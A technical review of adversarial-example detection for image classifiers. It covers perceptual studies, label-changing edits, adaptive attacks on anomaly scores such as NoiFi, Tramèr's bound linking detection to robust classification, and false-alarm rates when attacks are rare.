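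- People's average rating of how modified it looks differs from their rating of real images by no more than a tolerance Δ.

The definition covers effect and appearance but not the pattern of the change. Some of these attacks apply a norm budget in a generative model's latent space, the compressed representation from which the model produces an image. A small step there can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way.

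Fazlija and colleagues tested whether six such attacks were as inconspicuous as their designers hoped. Three changed colours. The simplest shifted an image's hue and saturation but kept its brightness, and another recoloured each region with colours realistic for it. The other three used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. All six targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. This training made ordinary small-norm attacks much harder.

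Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passed only if there was strong evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by less than 0.2, because failing to find a difference would not show that people see the images as equally real. None of the six attacks passed. The vision-language model GPT-4o also consistently flagged images from four of the six, without using a residual or the target model's gradient.

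This suggests that a detector could look for signs of editing across the whole image, at least for attacks of this quality. Newer attacks may leave fewer signs. *ScoreAdv* (2025) steers a diffusion model at each denoising step, aiming for a natural-looking image that misleads the target.

A picture generated from scratch has no perturbation, because there is no original to subtract. Fazlija and colleagues therefore exclude such pictures from their definition. A reconstruction can still produce a residual, but that residual is not an estimate of anything the attacker added.

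### Norms and human perception

The rotated images show that a change can have a large norm and still look harmless. Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a change with a small norm could mislead people. They showed each of 399 participants either unaltered images, attacks designed to look like the originals, or altered images designed to mislead both people and the classifier. They compared altered images whose changes had equal or similar norms, so this is a matched-norm control with people in place of the classifier.

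The ℓ0 row in the table uses handwritten digits and counts changed pixels. The attack changed 4.9% of pixels on average, and a researcher who edited the same digits by hand changed 4.5%. The other rows use CIFAR-10. All results are the average share of labels that people got right.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Made to look similar | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
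| ℓ2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People, like classifiers, respond to how a change is arranged as well as to its norm. Sharif and colleagues' experiment shows that these norms do not guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. It does not show that ordinary attacks are visible, because the CIFAR-10 changes were more than three times the common budget of 8/255, and the researchers acknowledge that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds.

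A larger behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that no pixel p-norm fitted human perception. Several alternatives also failed to fit it, including distances between a deep network's features and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The study surveyed 32 papers on adversarial examples and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

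*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a more favourable result for learned distances. It measured the distance between two images in the internal features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how people perceived the attacks in its own study. The two results need not conflict, because a distance can closely match average judgements over a chosen set of attacks and still be wrong for other images. They suggest testing such a distance on the particular changes a detector is likely to receive.

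### Small changes that alter the true label

When a small edit to an image makes people see a different digit, the correct answer has changed, and a model that keeps its old answer is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example. They contrast it with the usual kind, a sensitivity adversarial example, in which the model's output changes but the true label should stay the same.

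They built these examples from MNIST without using the target model. For each digit, their algorithm found the closest training image from another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moved the digit towards that image within the budget. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

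| Budget | Automated edits that changed the human label | Manual edits that did |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tried the edited digits on a classifier that provably kept its original label on 87% of test images under any perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 0.4. On edited digits within the same limit, the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones, about the level of guessing. The guarantee held the classifier to the original labels, which the edits had made incorrect.

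A smaller budget would not fully solve the problem, because images that show different things can be closer in norm than images that show the same thing. In one demonstration, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm left the bird recognisable. A classifier that ignores all changes up to that size misses the pineapple, but one that ignores only smaller changes may still err on larger ones that leave the bird intact.

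A distance would avoid this conflict if every image were closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because it would let anyone label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. This limitation applies equally to structure-based distances and norms.

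Defining malice by effect also misses label-changing edits if "effect" means a changed prediction. The prediction stays the same, as NoiFi's definition of a benign input requires, but it is now wrong because the true label has changed. A score based on the target model's response could also be low, because the model has learned to ignore the change. An autoencoder may not help either, because a well-drawn 5 is a normal digit and should leave a small residual.

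Comparing an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one might expose some edits that change a digit's true label. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even models robust only to very small perturbations were more vulnerable to such edits than undefended models. The two classifiers could therefore disagree about an edited digit, but a defender who trusted the robust one would often be wrong.

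## Attackers who know the anomaly score

Most of the attacks in the detection tests so far were computed only to mislead a classifier. An adaptive attack also takes the detector into account. If an attacker can keep a perturbation effective while making its structure look ordinary, a structure-based score will catch only attackers who don't know about the score.

### Hiding the structure of a perturbation

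Shahriar and colleagues argue that hiding a perturbation in this way undermines the attack, because a perturbation works by fitting the target model's sensitivities, and making it resemble random noise removes that fit. They write that optimising for stealth "directly contradicts the attacker's goal of inducing misclassification".

The argument holds exactly in a linear model. A perturbation that moves the model's score by 10 also produces a value of 10 when the model receives it alone, whatever image it came from, so the attacker cannot reduce one number without reducing the other.

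A neural network gives the attacker more ways to evade detection, because the classifier processes the whole image while NoiSec and NoiFi examine only the features of the residual. For example, a unit might output max(0, s − 1), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose s is 1.5 on a clean image, so the unit outputs 0.5, and the label changes if the output exceeds 1. A perturbation that adds 0.6 to s raises the output to 1.1 and changes the label. The perturbation alone gives s = 0.6, and its shuffled copies give s near 0, so the unit outputs 0 for all of them. The unit therefore adds nothing to NoiFi's score, which is the average distance between the residual's features and those of its shuffled copies.

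NoiFi uses 512 features, and an attacker would have to keep all of them ordinary. An input from UT-HAR, the WiFi dataset of human activities, has 45,000 values, so for small changes, holding the features steady rules out at most 512 of 45,000 directions. If these were unrelated to the directions that change the label, the attacker would need a perturbation only about 0.6% larger. If they included every direction that changes the label, as in the linear model, no perturbation would work. Real networks fall between these two cases, and only testing can show where. Many earlier structure-based detectors lost most of their effectiveness under adaptive testing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detection methods and concluded that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

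### Adaptive tests of NoiSec and NoiFi

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiSec against an adaptive attacker who adjusts only the perturbation budget, ε. They ran BIM on CIFAR-10 with ε from 0.0001 to 0.5. NoiSec's AUROC was mostly above 0.90 once ε reached 0.002. Below that level, fewer than 20% of attacks succeeded.

This attacker knows that large perturbations are conspicuous but does not exploit how NoiSec computes its score. BIM computed the direction of every perturbation from the classifier alone. The test therefore shows that NoiSec works over a wide range of norms, but not whether an attacker can evade it by changing a perturbation's structure.

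The test of NoiFi is much more demanding. Shahriar and colleagues used an attack that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − w · α(δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the classifier's loss, α(δ) is NoiFi's score computed on the perturbation, and w is the weight given to stealth. With w = 0, the attack ignores the detector. They tried eight other weights, from 0.00001 to 100, and five budgets from 0.05 to 0.15, all on UT-HAR. They also generated several candidates for each input and kept the misclassified one with the lowest score.

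At every budget, the attack succeeded less often as the weight on stealth increased. NoiFi's AUROC stayed close to 1 throughout. Both results support the argument that hiding a perturbation's structure weakens the perturbation.

The falling success rate and the AUROC are also slightly puzzling together. Shahriar and colleagues explain the falling success rate by saying that the attack pushes perturbations towards benign random noise. But noise-like perturbations should receive low scores, which would lower the AUROC. The AUROC may cover only the attacks that still succeeded, as their discussion suggests, or the attack may have reduced the score it was optimising without reducing the one that NoiFi computes.

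The two scores can differ because the attack scores δ itself, while NoiFi scores the residual, an imperfect estimate of δ. Shahriar and colleagues reason that an attacker controls δ and doesn't need to estimate it, but a fully adaptive attack would also have to account for the autoencoder.

Shahriar and colleagues also excluded attacks that work without gradients because they considered them too slow for live WiFi sensing. They measured 4.4 milliseconds for FGSM, 80 for PGD, 242 for Square, and 37.2 seconds for HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Their reason is not entirely convincing, since Square takes only three times as long as PGD, which they did test. Their adaptive attack processes 100 shuffled copies at each of 100 steps, or 10,000 copies per candidate, so a strict time limit would probably exclude it too. An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation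 in advance doesn't face this limit.

A defence can make the gradient unhelpful to an attacker without removing the perturbations that would succeed, which is called gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the defence looks stronger than it is. One way to check for this is to test it with attacks that don't use gradients.

The evidence also comes from a single dataset and from NoiFi's own designers. Their code is public, so another group could repeat the test on other data and include the autoencoder in the attack. Until then, an AUROC near 1 is a promising result against one adaptive attack.

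### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge claims about detectors without designing a new attack. Its main theorem concerns a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. Such a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each input within ε of x.

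Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that always returns a label:

1. Run the detector on the received input x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x, and the detector is robust on x at distance ε. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ is also correct. The new classifier is therefore correct on every input within ε/2 of x.

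A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let x be 0 and ε be 8. The detector labels inputs correctly up to a distance of 2, rejects those between 2 and 8, and accepts those beyond 8 with a wrong label. For an input at 4, the search covers 0 to 8, and every point the detector accepts there has the right label. For an input at 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and could return the wrong label of a point at 8.5.

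The theorem holds for any metric, including the Mahalanobis distance, and for any detection method. If attackers limited to perturbations of size ε could never hide the structure of those perturbations, that structure would also be enough to recover the correct label for perturbations of size up to ε/2.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it has a different label. If x̂ is within ε of x and has the wrong label, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must label the midpoint correctly and the detector rejects x̂.

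These constructions are too inefficient to give engineers a practical classifier, because searching every input within ε/2 of an image is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative because the constructions need no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computation does. Nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust just by computing for longer on each input.

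Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. With the limits doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255.

### Checking a reported result

To apply the theorem to a published detector, Tramèr uses the bound

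robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − miss rate − clean error,

where the miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector fails to flag. The bound is cautious, because it counts an input twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it.

For example, Raghuram and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 detector against adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4. The detector had a false positive rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19%, and the classifier's clean error was 5%. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, this would give a classifier with 56% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

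Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, including two structure-based ones from the earlier section on metrics. The results reported for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time.

| Detector | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

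Such a gap does not prove a result wrong. The detector could be a breakthrough, but its designers would then have solved a much harder problem without realizing it. More often, they tested only fixed attacks. Their figures may be accurate for those attacks but give little evidence of how the detector handles every perturbation within the budget. The results of Raghuram and colleagues suggest that even an adaptive attack can be too weak to find the worst case.

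The same arithmetic applies to NoiSec. In the 2024 preprint, it caught 99.2% of white-box PGD attacks at a false positive rate of at most 1%, and the classifier's clean error was 16.7%. If the false positive rate were the same on ordinary images, these figures would imply a robust accuracy of at least 81.5%. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of only 0.28, so the corresponding classifier would need that accuracy against perturbations half that size, 0.14. This is unremarkable, given that the robust classifier of Ilyas and colleagues had 90.8% accuracy on clean images and 70.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

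The same rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, however, would imply a classifier with 81.5% accuracy at 8/255, higher than the 70.69% reached by the best model in *Auto-ART*. NoiSec's test with varying budgets extends well past 16/255, but it reports AUROC, and the comparison requires a specific pair of false positive and miss rates. Tramèr points out that AUROC cannot be converted into a useful bound.

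### Attacks on the score itself

An attacker may also target an anomaly detector that doesn't protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) studies detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. The detector divides a photograph into 1,024 patches and represents each by 384 features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. It measures how far each patch is from the most similar patch in a few photographs of normal parts. The photograph's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

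Khan and Krawczyk's attack raises the scores of normal parts and lowers those of defective ones. Nearest-neighbour distances give unstable gradients, so they trained a small network to predict the distances and ran PGD on its output, with a budget of 8/255.

They also built a defence that needs no retraining of DINOv2. It scores eight slightly shifted versions of the photograph and takes the median score for each patch, because small shifts disrupt a perturbation's alignment with the patch grid. A second small network is meant to restore perturbed features to their clean values. Their adaptive attack takes the gradient through the whole defence. The table gives AUROC with four normal reference photographs.

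| Dataset | No attack or defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Without a defence, the attack reversed the ranking, so defective parts mostly scored below normal ones. The defence recovered much of the loss on MVTec-AD but less on the other two datasets. On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD. An attacker who knows the defence can still use PGD, so the PGD result of 0.618 is the better estimate of the worst case on VisA. A stronger attack might lower it further.

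The defence looked much better against an ℓ2 attack, with an AUROC of 0.936 on MVTec-AD. The ℓ2 budget was only 0.25, whereas changing every value in such a photograph by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24, so the difference in AUROC may reflect the size of the attack more than the choice of norm.

These results show that a distance in learned features can be easy to manipulate, but they do not refute the argument for NoiFi. Khan and Krawczyk's attacker only has to change the score. An attacker facing NoiFi also has to change the classifier's label, and the argument for NoiFi depends on those two goals conflicting.

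### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests detectors against an attacker who has both goals. The paper's own detector keeps the classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier returns "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

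They trained the verifier on attacks that fool the classifier, are hard for the verifier, and produce internal activations like those of the target class. To measure this resemblance, they built a signature for each class from up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from attacks aimed at that class. They penalised attacks for deviating from the target class's signature and trained the verifier to return the original label anyway. The signatures are used only during training.

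Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector using its own score, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For each test, they kept 1,000 attacks that had changed the label to the attacker's chosen class. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of these attacks that the detector accepted at a false positive rate of about 5%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
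| Verifier | 0.791 / 57.2% | 0.808 / 56.9% | 0.799 / 51.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance in features | 0.006 / 100.0% | 0.162 / 97.0% | 0.118 / 99.7% |
| Learned score on activations | 0.030 / 98.0% | 0.083 / 98.6% | 0.370 / 100.0% |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.027 / 99.4% | 0.091 / 97.2% | 0.016 / 99.9% |

The Mahalanobis score here uses the variance of each feature but ignores correlations between features, so it is simpler than the detector of Lee and colleagues. Even for a simpler detector, the failure on CIFAR-10 was severe, with almost every attack scoring as more normal than almost every clean image. The attacker could change the label and make the features look ordinary at the same time, which should be difficult if the optimistic argument is right.

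The verifier did much better, but at a false positive rate of 1% it still caught only 22% to 29% of the attacks. Its advantage came from adaptive training, not from the signatures. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing adaptive training reduced the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010. Removing only the signatures raised the average AUROC from 0.791 to 0.832, although it made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

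The protection did not carry over reliably to another norm. The verifier accepted about 95% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain part of this difference. Changing every value by 8/255, the budget used in training, gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 5.2 for a 96 × 96 one, the standard size in STL-10. An ℓ2 budget of 3 therefore exceeds the largest ℓ2 norm allowed in training for the small images but not for the large ones.

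By Tramèr's bound, the CIFAR-10 result is modest. The classifier's clean error is 7.0%, the detector's false positive rate is 5.6%, and its miss rate under PGD is 57.2%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255. The equivalent classifier would have 30% accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. The verifier's figures are less impressive than those of many earlier detectors, but they could be true without a breakthrough in classification.

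## Choosing an anomaly score

An operator has to choose a score that fits the available access, data and computing time. A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet can't inspect its internal features, and a roadside camera may have only milliseconds for each image. The choice also depends on which harmless changes are likely to appear in the inputs, because different changes cause false alarms in each family of scores.

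| Score | What it measures | Access and data | Cost per input | Benign inputs likely to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | Size of the estimated perturbation | Clean inputs, no target model | One pass through an autoencoder | Strong noise, sensor faults, scenes that the autoencoder rebuilds badly |
| Image statistics | Frequencies, edges and textures | Clean inputs and real or simulated attacks, no target model | Simple filters or one pass through a separate network | Compression, noise, unusual textures |
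| Distance in the model's features | How unusual the input is to the target model | The model's internal features, clean inputs, sometimes attacks | One or a few passes through the target model | Unfamiliar objects, compression |
| Relation to trusted examples | Whether the model treats the input as it treats trusted ones | The model's weights, trusted inputs | Hundreds or thousands of passes | Unfamiliar objects, cameras missing from the trusted set |

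All of these scores except the residual norm are based on structure. NoiSec and NoiFi belong with the feature distances, although they need an autoencoder as well as the target model.

### Hand-built features and simulated noise

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, built a detector that never uses the target model. It describes an image with 51 numbers:

- Nine describe the image's frequencies, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands.
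- Thirty-nine describe gradients, which here means changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels and has nothing to do with a model's loss. Thirty-six of them form a histogram of edge directions.
- Two measure the density of edges and the strength of textures.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier, such as a set of 100 decision trees, then decides whether the image is adversarial. These features capture spatial arrangement and, to some extent, how unusual an image is compared with the rest of the data, but they carry no information about gradient alignment.

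Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when training and testing used the same attack, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when the attacks differed. The lowest accuracy came from a small neural network trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images. Its AUROC on that test was 0.992, which means the score still ranked almost every attacked image above almost every clean one, but the decision threshold was wrong for the new attack. A threshold set on clean images alone might have avoided much of the drop in accuracy.

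Perturbation size also affects this structure-based detector. Yang and colleagues tested it on images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Its detection accuracy rose from 86.8% when perturbations were limited to 16/255 to 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit.

They also prove that a linear rule can separate a clean image from its attacked version if the attack moves the features far enough. The proof constructs a new rule for each pair of images, so it does not show that one rule works for all of them. The proof would apply equally to an image and a copy with benign noise.

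Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (CVPR 2025), train a detector on simulated noise:

1. They run FGSM on 1,000 images and fit a Gaussian distribution to the perturbations, including the covariance between values.
2. For each training batch, they randomly shift the mean and covariance, then draw new noise from the result.
3. They keep the noise only along sharp edges in the prominent parts of an image.
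4. They add it to half of the images in the batch and train a network to distinguish these from the untouched half.

The random shifts are meant to cover the noise of unseen attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes, the AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.994 for eight such attacks with a budget of 4/255. It was between 0.922 and 0.988 for five generative-model attacks, whose perturbations concentrate in detailed areas. Without the restriction to edges, the AUROC for one of these five fell from 0.922 to 0.523. The detector therefore depends on both the noise's pattern and its location in the image.

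The detector takes about 49 milliseconds per image, compared with 4 seconds for EPSAD, a diffusion-based detector. When Wang and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.909. They gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and other weights might produce a stronger attack.

Their theory does not explain why the detector should ignore benign noise. It models adversarial noise as independent Gaussian values and treats two kinds of noise as close if their means and standard deviations are similar, so sensor noise of the same strength would also be close to adversarial noise. The fitted covariance can capture patterns that the theory leaves out, but the training data contain no noisy images labelled benign.

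Detectors that don't use the target model may learn to recognise an attack method instead of anything the target responds to. In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained one network to extract perturbations from CIFAR-10 images and another to recognise them. After training on DeepFool attacks against one classifier, the detector was 89% to 90% accurate on DeepFool attacks against two other classifiers. It was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on PGD and on Carlini and Wagner's attack. Such a detector can work on a new target model but may fail on a new attack method.

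On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues measured about 58% accuracy for MagNet and more than 99.9% for their own detector. But their detector was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, while MagNet was trained only on clean images, so the gap partly reflects the advantage of knowing the attacks in advance.

### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model processes a test input the same way it processes inputs the defender trusts. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the test input, using the model's original prediction as the test input's label. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

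Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four sets of altered weights. A new aeroplane photograph with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. An attacked photograph with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. The detector flags inputs whose correlations with the trusted set are low.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM. These results come from an offline version that needs all the test inputs at once. It uses the correlations to place every input on a map, then scores each test input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

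Keenan and colleagues think the offline version performs better partly because anomalous inputs resemble each other and form clusters. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, there may be no cluster to find. They also built an online version that judges inputs one at a time, but they tested it on backdoors and unfamiliar images, not on adversarial perturbations.

Among the three senses of structure, this score is closest to gradient alignment, because it depends on the target model. The relevant gradients are different, though. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

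∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ_w ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(z′) are the gradients of the losses on inputs z and z′ with respect to the model's weights, not the pixels, and Σ_w describes the random changes to those weights.

The theoretical argument for the method is also about backdoors. A hidden backdoor has to use weights that barely affect clean inputs, or the model's ordinary accuracy would fall and reveal it. A clean model under a PGD attack contains no such mechanism, so only the experiments support using the method to detect adversarial perturbations.

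The method took about 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 sets of weights on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and about 15 milliseconds with 250. A trusted set of only 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 for one backdoor, though the method needs additional clean images to guide the weight changes.

The trusted images should resemble those the system will receive. When Keenan and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the trusted images, the AUROC of one online version fell from 0.997 to 0.717. A version that averages over the whole trusted set stayed at 0.985. A related score separated CIFAR-10 images from very different pictures with an AUROC of 0.939. That separation is useful in a general anomaly monitor but would cause false alarms in a detector meant only for attacks.

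### How the benign test inputs decide the result

The benign inputs in a test can determine which score performs better, even when the attacks stay the same. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, suppose an attacker uses a substitute model and shifts three quarters of the values in the right direction. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, a cosine of 0.5 with the weights, and an effect of 48 on the model's score. The table compares two anomaly scores, the true ℓ2 norm and the size of this effect.

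| Benign inputs | ℓ2 norm | Typical effect | AUROC of the norm | AUROC of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint sensor noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled copies of the attack | 1.74 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Strong random noise | 5.54 | 5.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression with a cosine of 0.9 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The norm looks like a perfect score when the only harmless perturbations in a test are faint noise, but it can't distinguish adversarial perturbations from their shuffled copies, which have the same norm by design. The structure-based score has an advantage when the test uses any random noise, and loses it when a harmless change happens to align with the weights. Real scores would overlap more than these, but the same reversals can occur.

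Most of the recent results come from the comparison that is easiest for a norm-based score. Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) all compare attacked images with ordinary ones. A high AUROC in such a test might partly reflect sensitivity to any disturbance, adversarial or not. The NoiSec and NoiFi tests match the norms of adversarial and benign perturbations, but the benign ones are mostly random noise. Perturbation Forgery's 0.99 and NoiFi's 1.000 therefore don't show which detector is better.

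A more informative evaluation would report four sets of benign inputs separately:

- Unaltered inputs from the intended source, with whatever noise they naturally contain. Their norms will usually not match those of the attacks.
- Shuffled perturbations, as matched-norm controls.
- Random noise at the strengths that the sensor actually produces.
- Structured but harmless changes, such as JPEG compression, rain, watermarks and fixed sensor patterns, including some with the same norms as the attacks.

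The detector should use the same threshold for every image set. Choosing a new threshold for each set hides the false alarms that would follow a change in the weather or the file format. Pooling the sets would also hide them, because many easy images can outweigh a few JPEGs that nearly always trigger an alarm.

AUROC alone is not enough for this comparison. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations to identify jailbreak prompts, and varied the detectors' reference examples. For one model, the detection rate for one jailbreak family ranged from 0% to 100%, while the AUROC over all families stayed fairly stable. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial examples from a record of a model's internal computation, also reports recall at a 1% false positive rate and the false positive rate at 95% recall.

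### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A million inputs would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, or 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, would be real attacks.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

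rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of inputs that are attacks. Half of the alarms are real when f = rπ/(1 − π). Here that requires a false positive rate of 0.0099%, or about one benign input in 10,100.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
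| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.0099% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The same detector would be much more useful where attacks are common. At a false positive rate of 1%, half of its alarms would be real if one input in 100 were an attack.

Published false positive rates are often well above these levels. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports results for an existing detector, A²D, on CIFAR-10. One version caught 94.0% of attacks on average but flagged 13.4% of benign images. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every attack it caught. Another version caught 77.5% of attacks and flagged 3.6% of benign images, which would mean about 460 false alarms per caught attack. False alarms are especially harmful in the paper's system because it tries to restore the correct label by attacking an image again,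 and doing so to a benign image can create a new adversarial example.

When attacks are rare, giving up some recall for a lower false positive rate can be worthwhile. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, lowering recall from 99% to 90% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 50% to 47%. If the change also halves the false positive rate, the share rises to 64%. One detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives up a little recall for substantially fewer false positives. The false positive rate of another detector in the paper's comparison rises rapidly as the perturbation budget grows.

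Confirming such low rates also takes a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent benign inputs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.0099% therefore takes about 30,000 benign inputs with no false alarms. Yang and colleagues had 3,000 clean images per attack, including the ones they used for training. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, the actual rate could have been 0.1%, about ten times too high. The inputs also have to be varied, since 30,000 frames from one camera on one sunny afternoon are little help in estimating the false positive rate in rain.

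### Combining a norm with a structure-based score

A norm-based score detects large changes, including faults and conspicuous patches, whether or not the target model responds to them in isolation. A structure-based score detects perturbations too small to stand out from the normal variation in the residual's size. Neither reliably detects a rotated image that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to flag an input if either exceeds its threshold. This gives recall at least as high as either score alone, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each score has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, and it is 1.99% if the false alarms are independent. Setting each threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 1%, whether or not the false alarms are independent.

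Shahriar and colleagues' results for white-box attacks on UT-HAR show what this rule could gain. MagNet did well on FGSM, where NoiFi was weak, and badly on the other three attacks, where NoiFi was strong. Averaged over the four attacks, NoiFi's recall was 86% and MagNet's was 28%, but flagging an input when either detector did would have raised recall to at least 99%. This estimate is optimistic because the thresholds behind these results may differ from one attack to another, and an operator would have to fix both thresholds in advance.

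Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds lowers both the false alarm rate and the recall. If each score has a 1% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 0.01%. If each score has 99% recall and the misses are independent, the combined recall is 98%. At these rates, about half of the alarms are real when one input in 10,000 is an attack.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Heavy compression can leave a large residual and also disturb the model's features, so the two scores may raise false alarms on the same images. If one in ten of the norm's false alarms also triggers the structure-based score, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and only 9% of alarms are real. The rule also makes evasion easier, because an attacker has to keep only one score below its threshold, and a small perturbation automatically does so for the norm.

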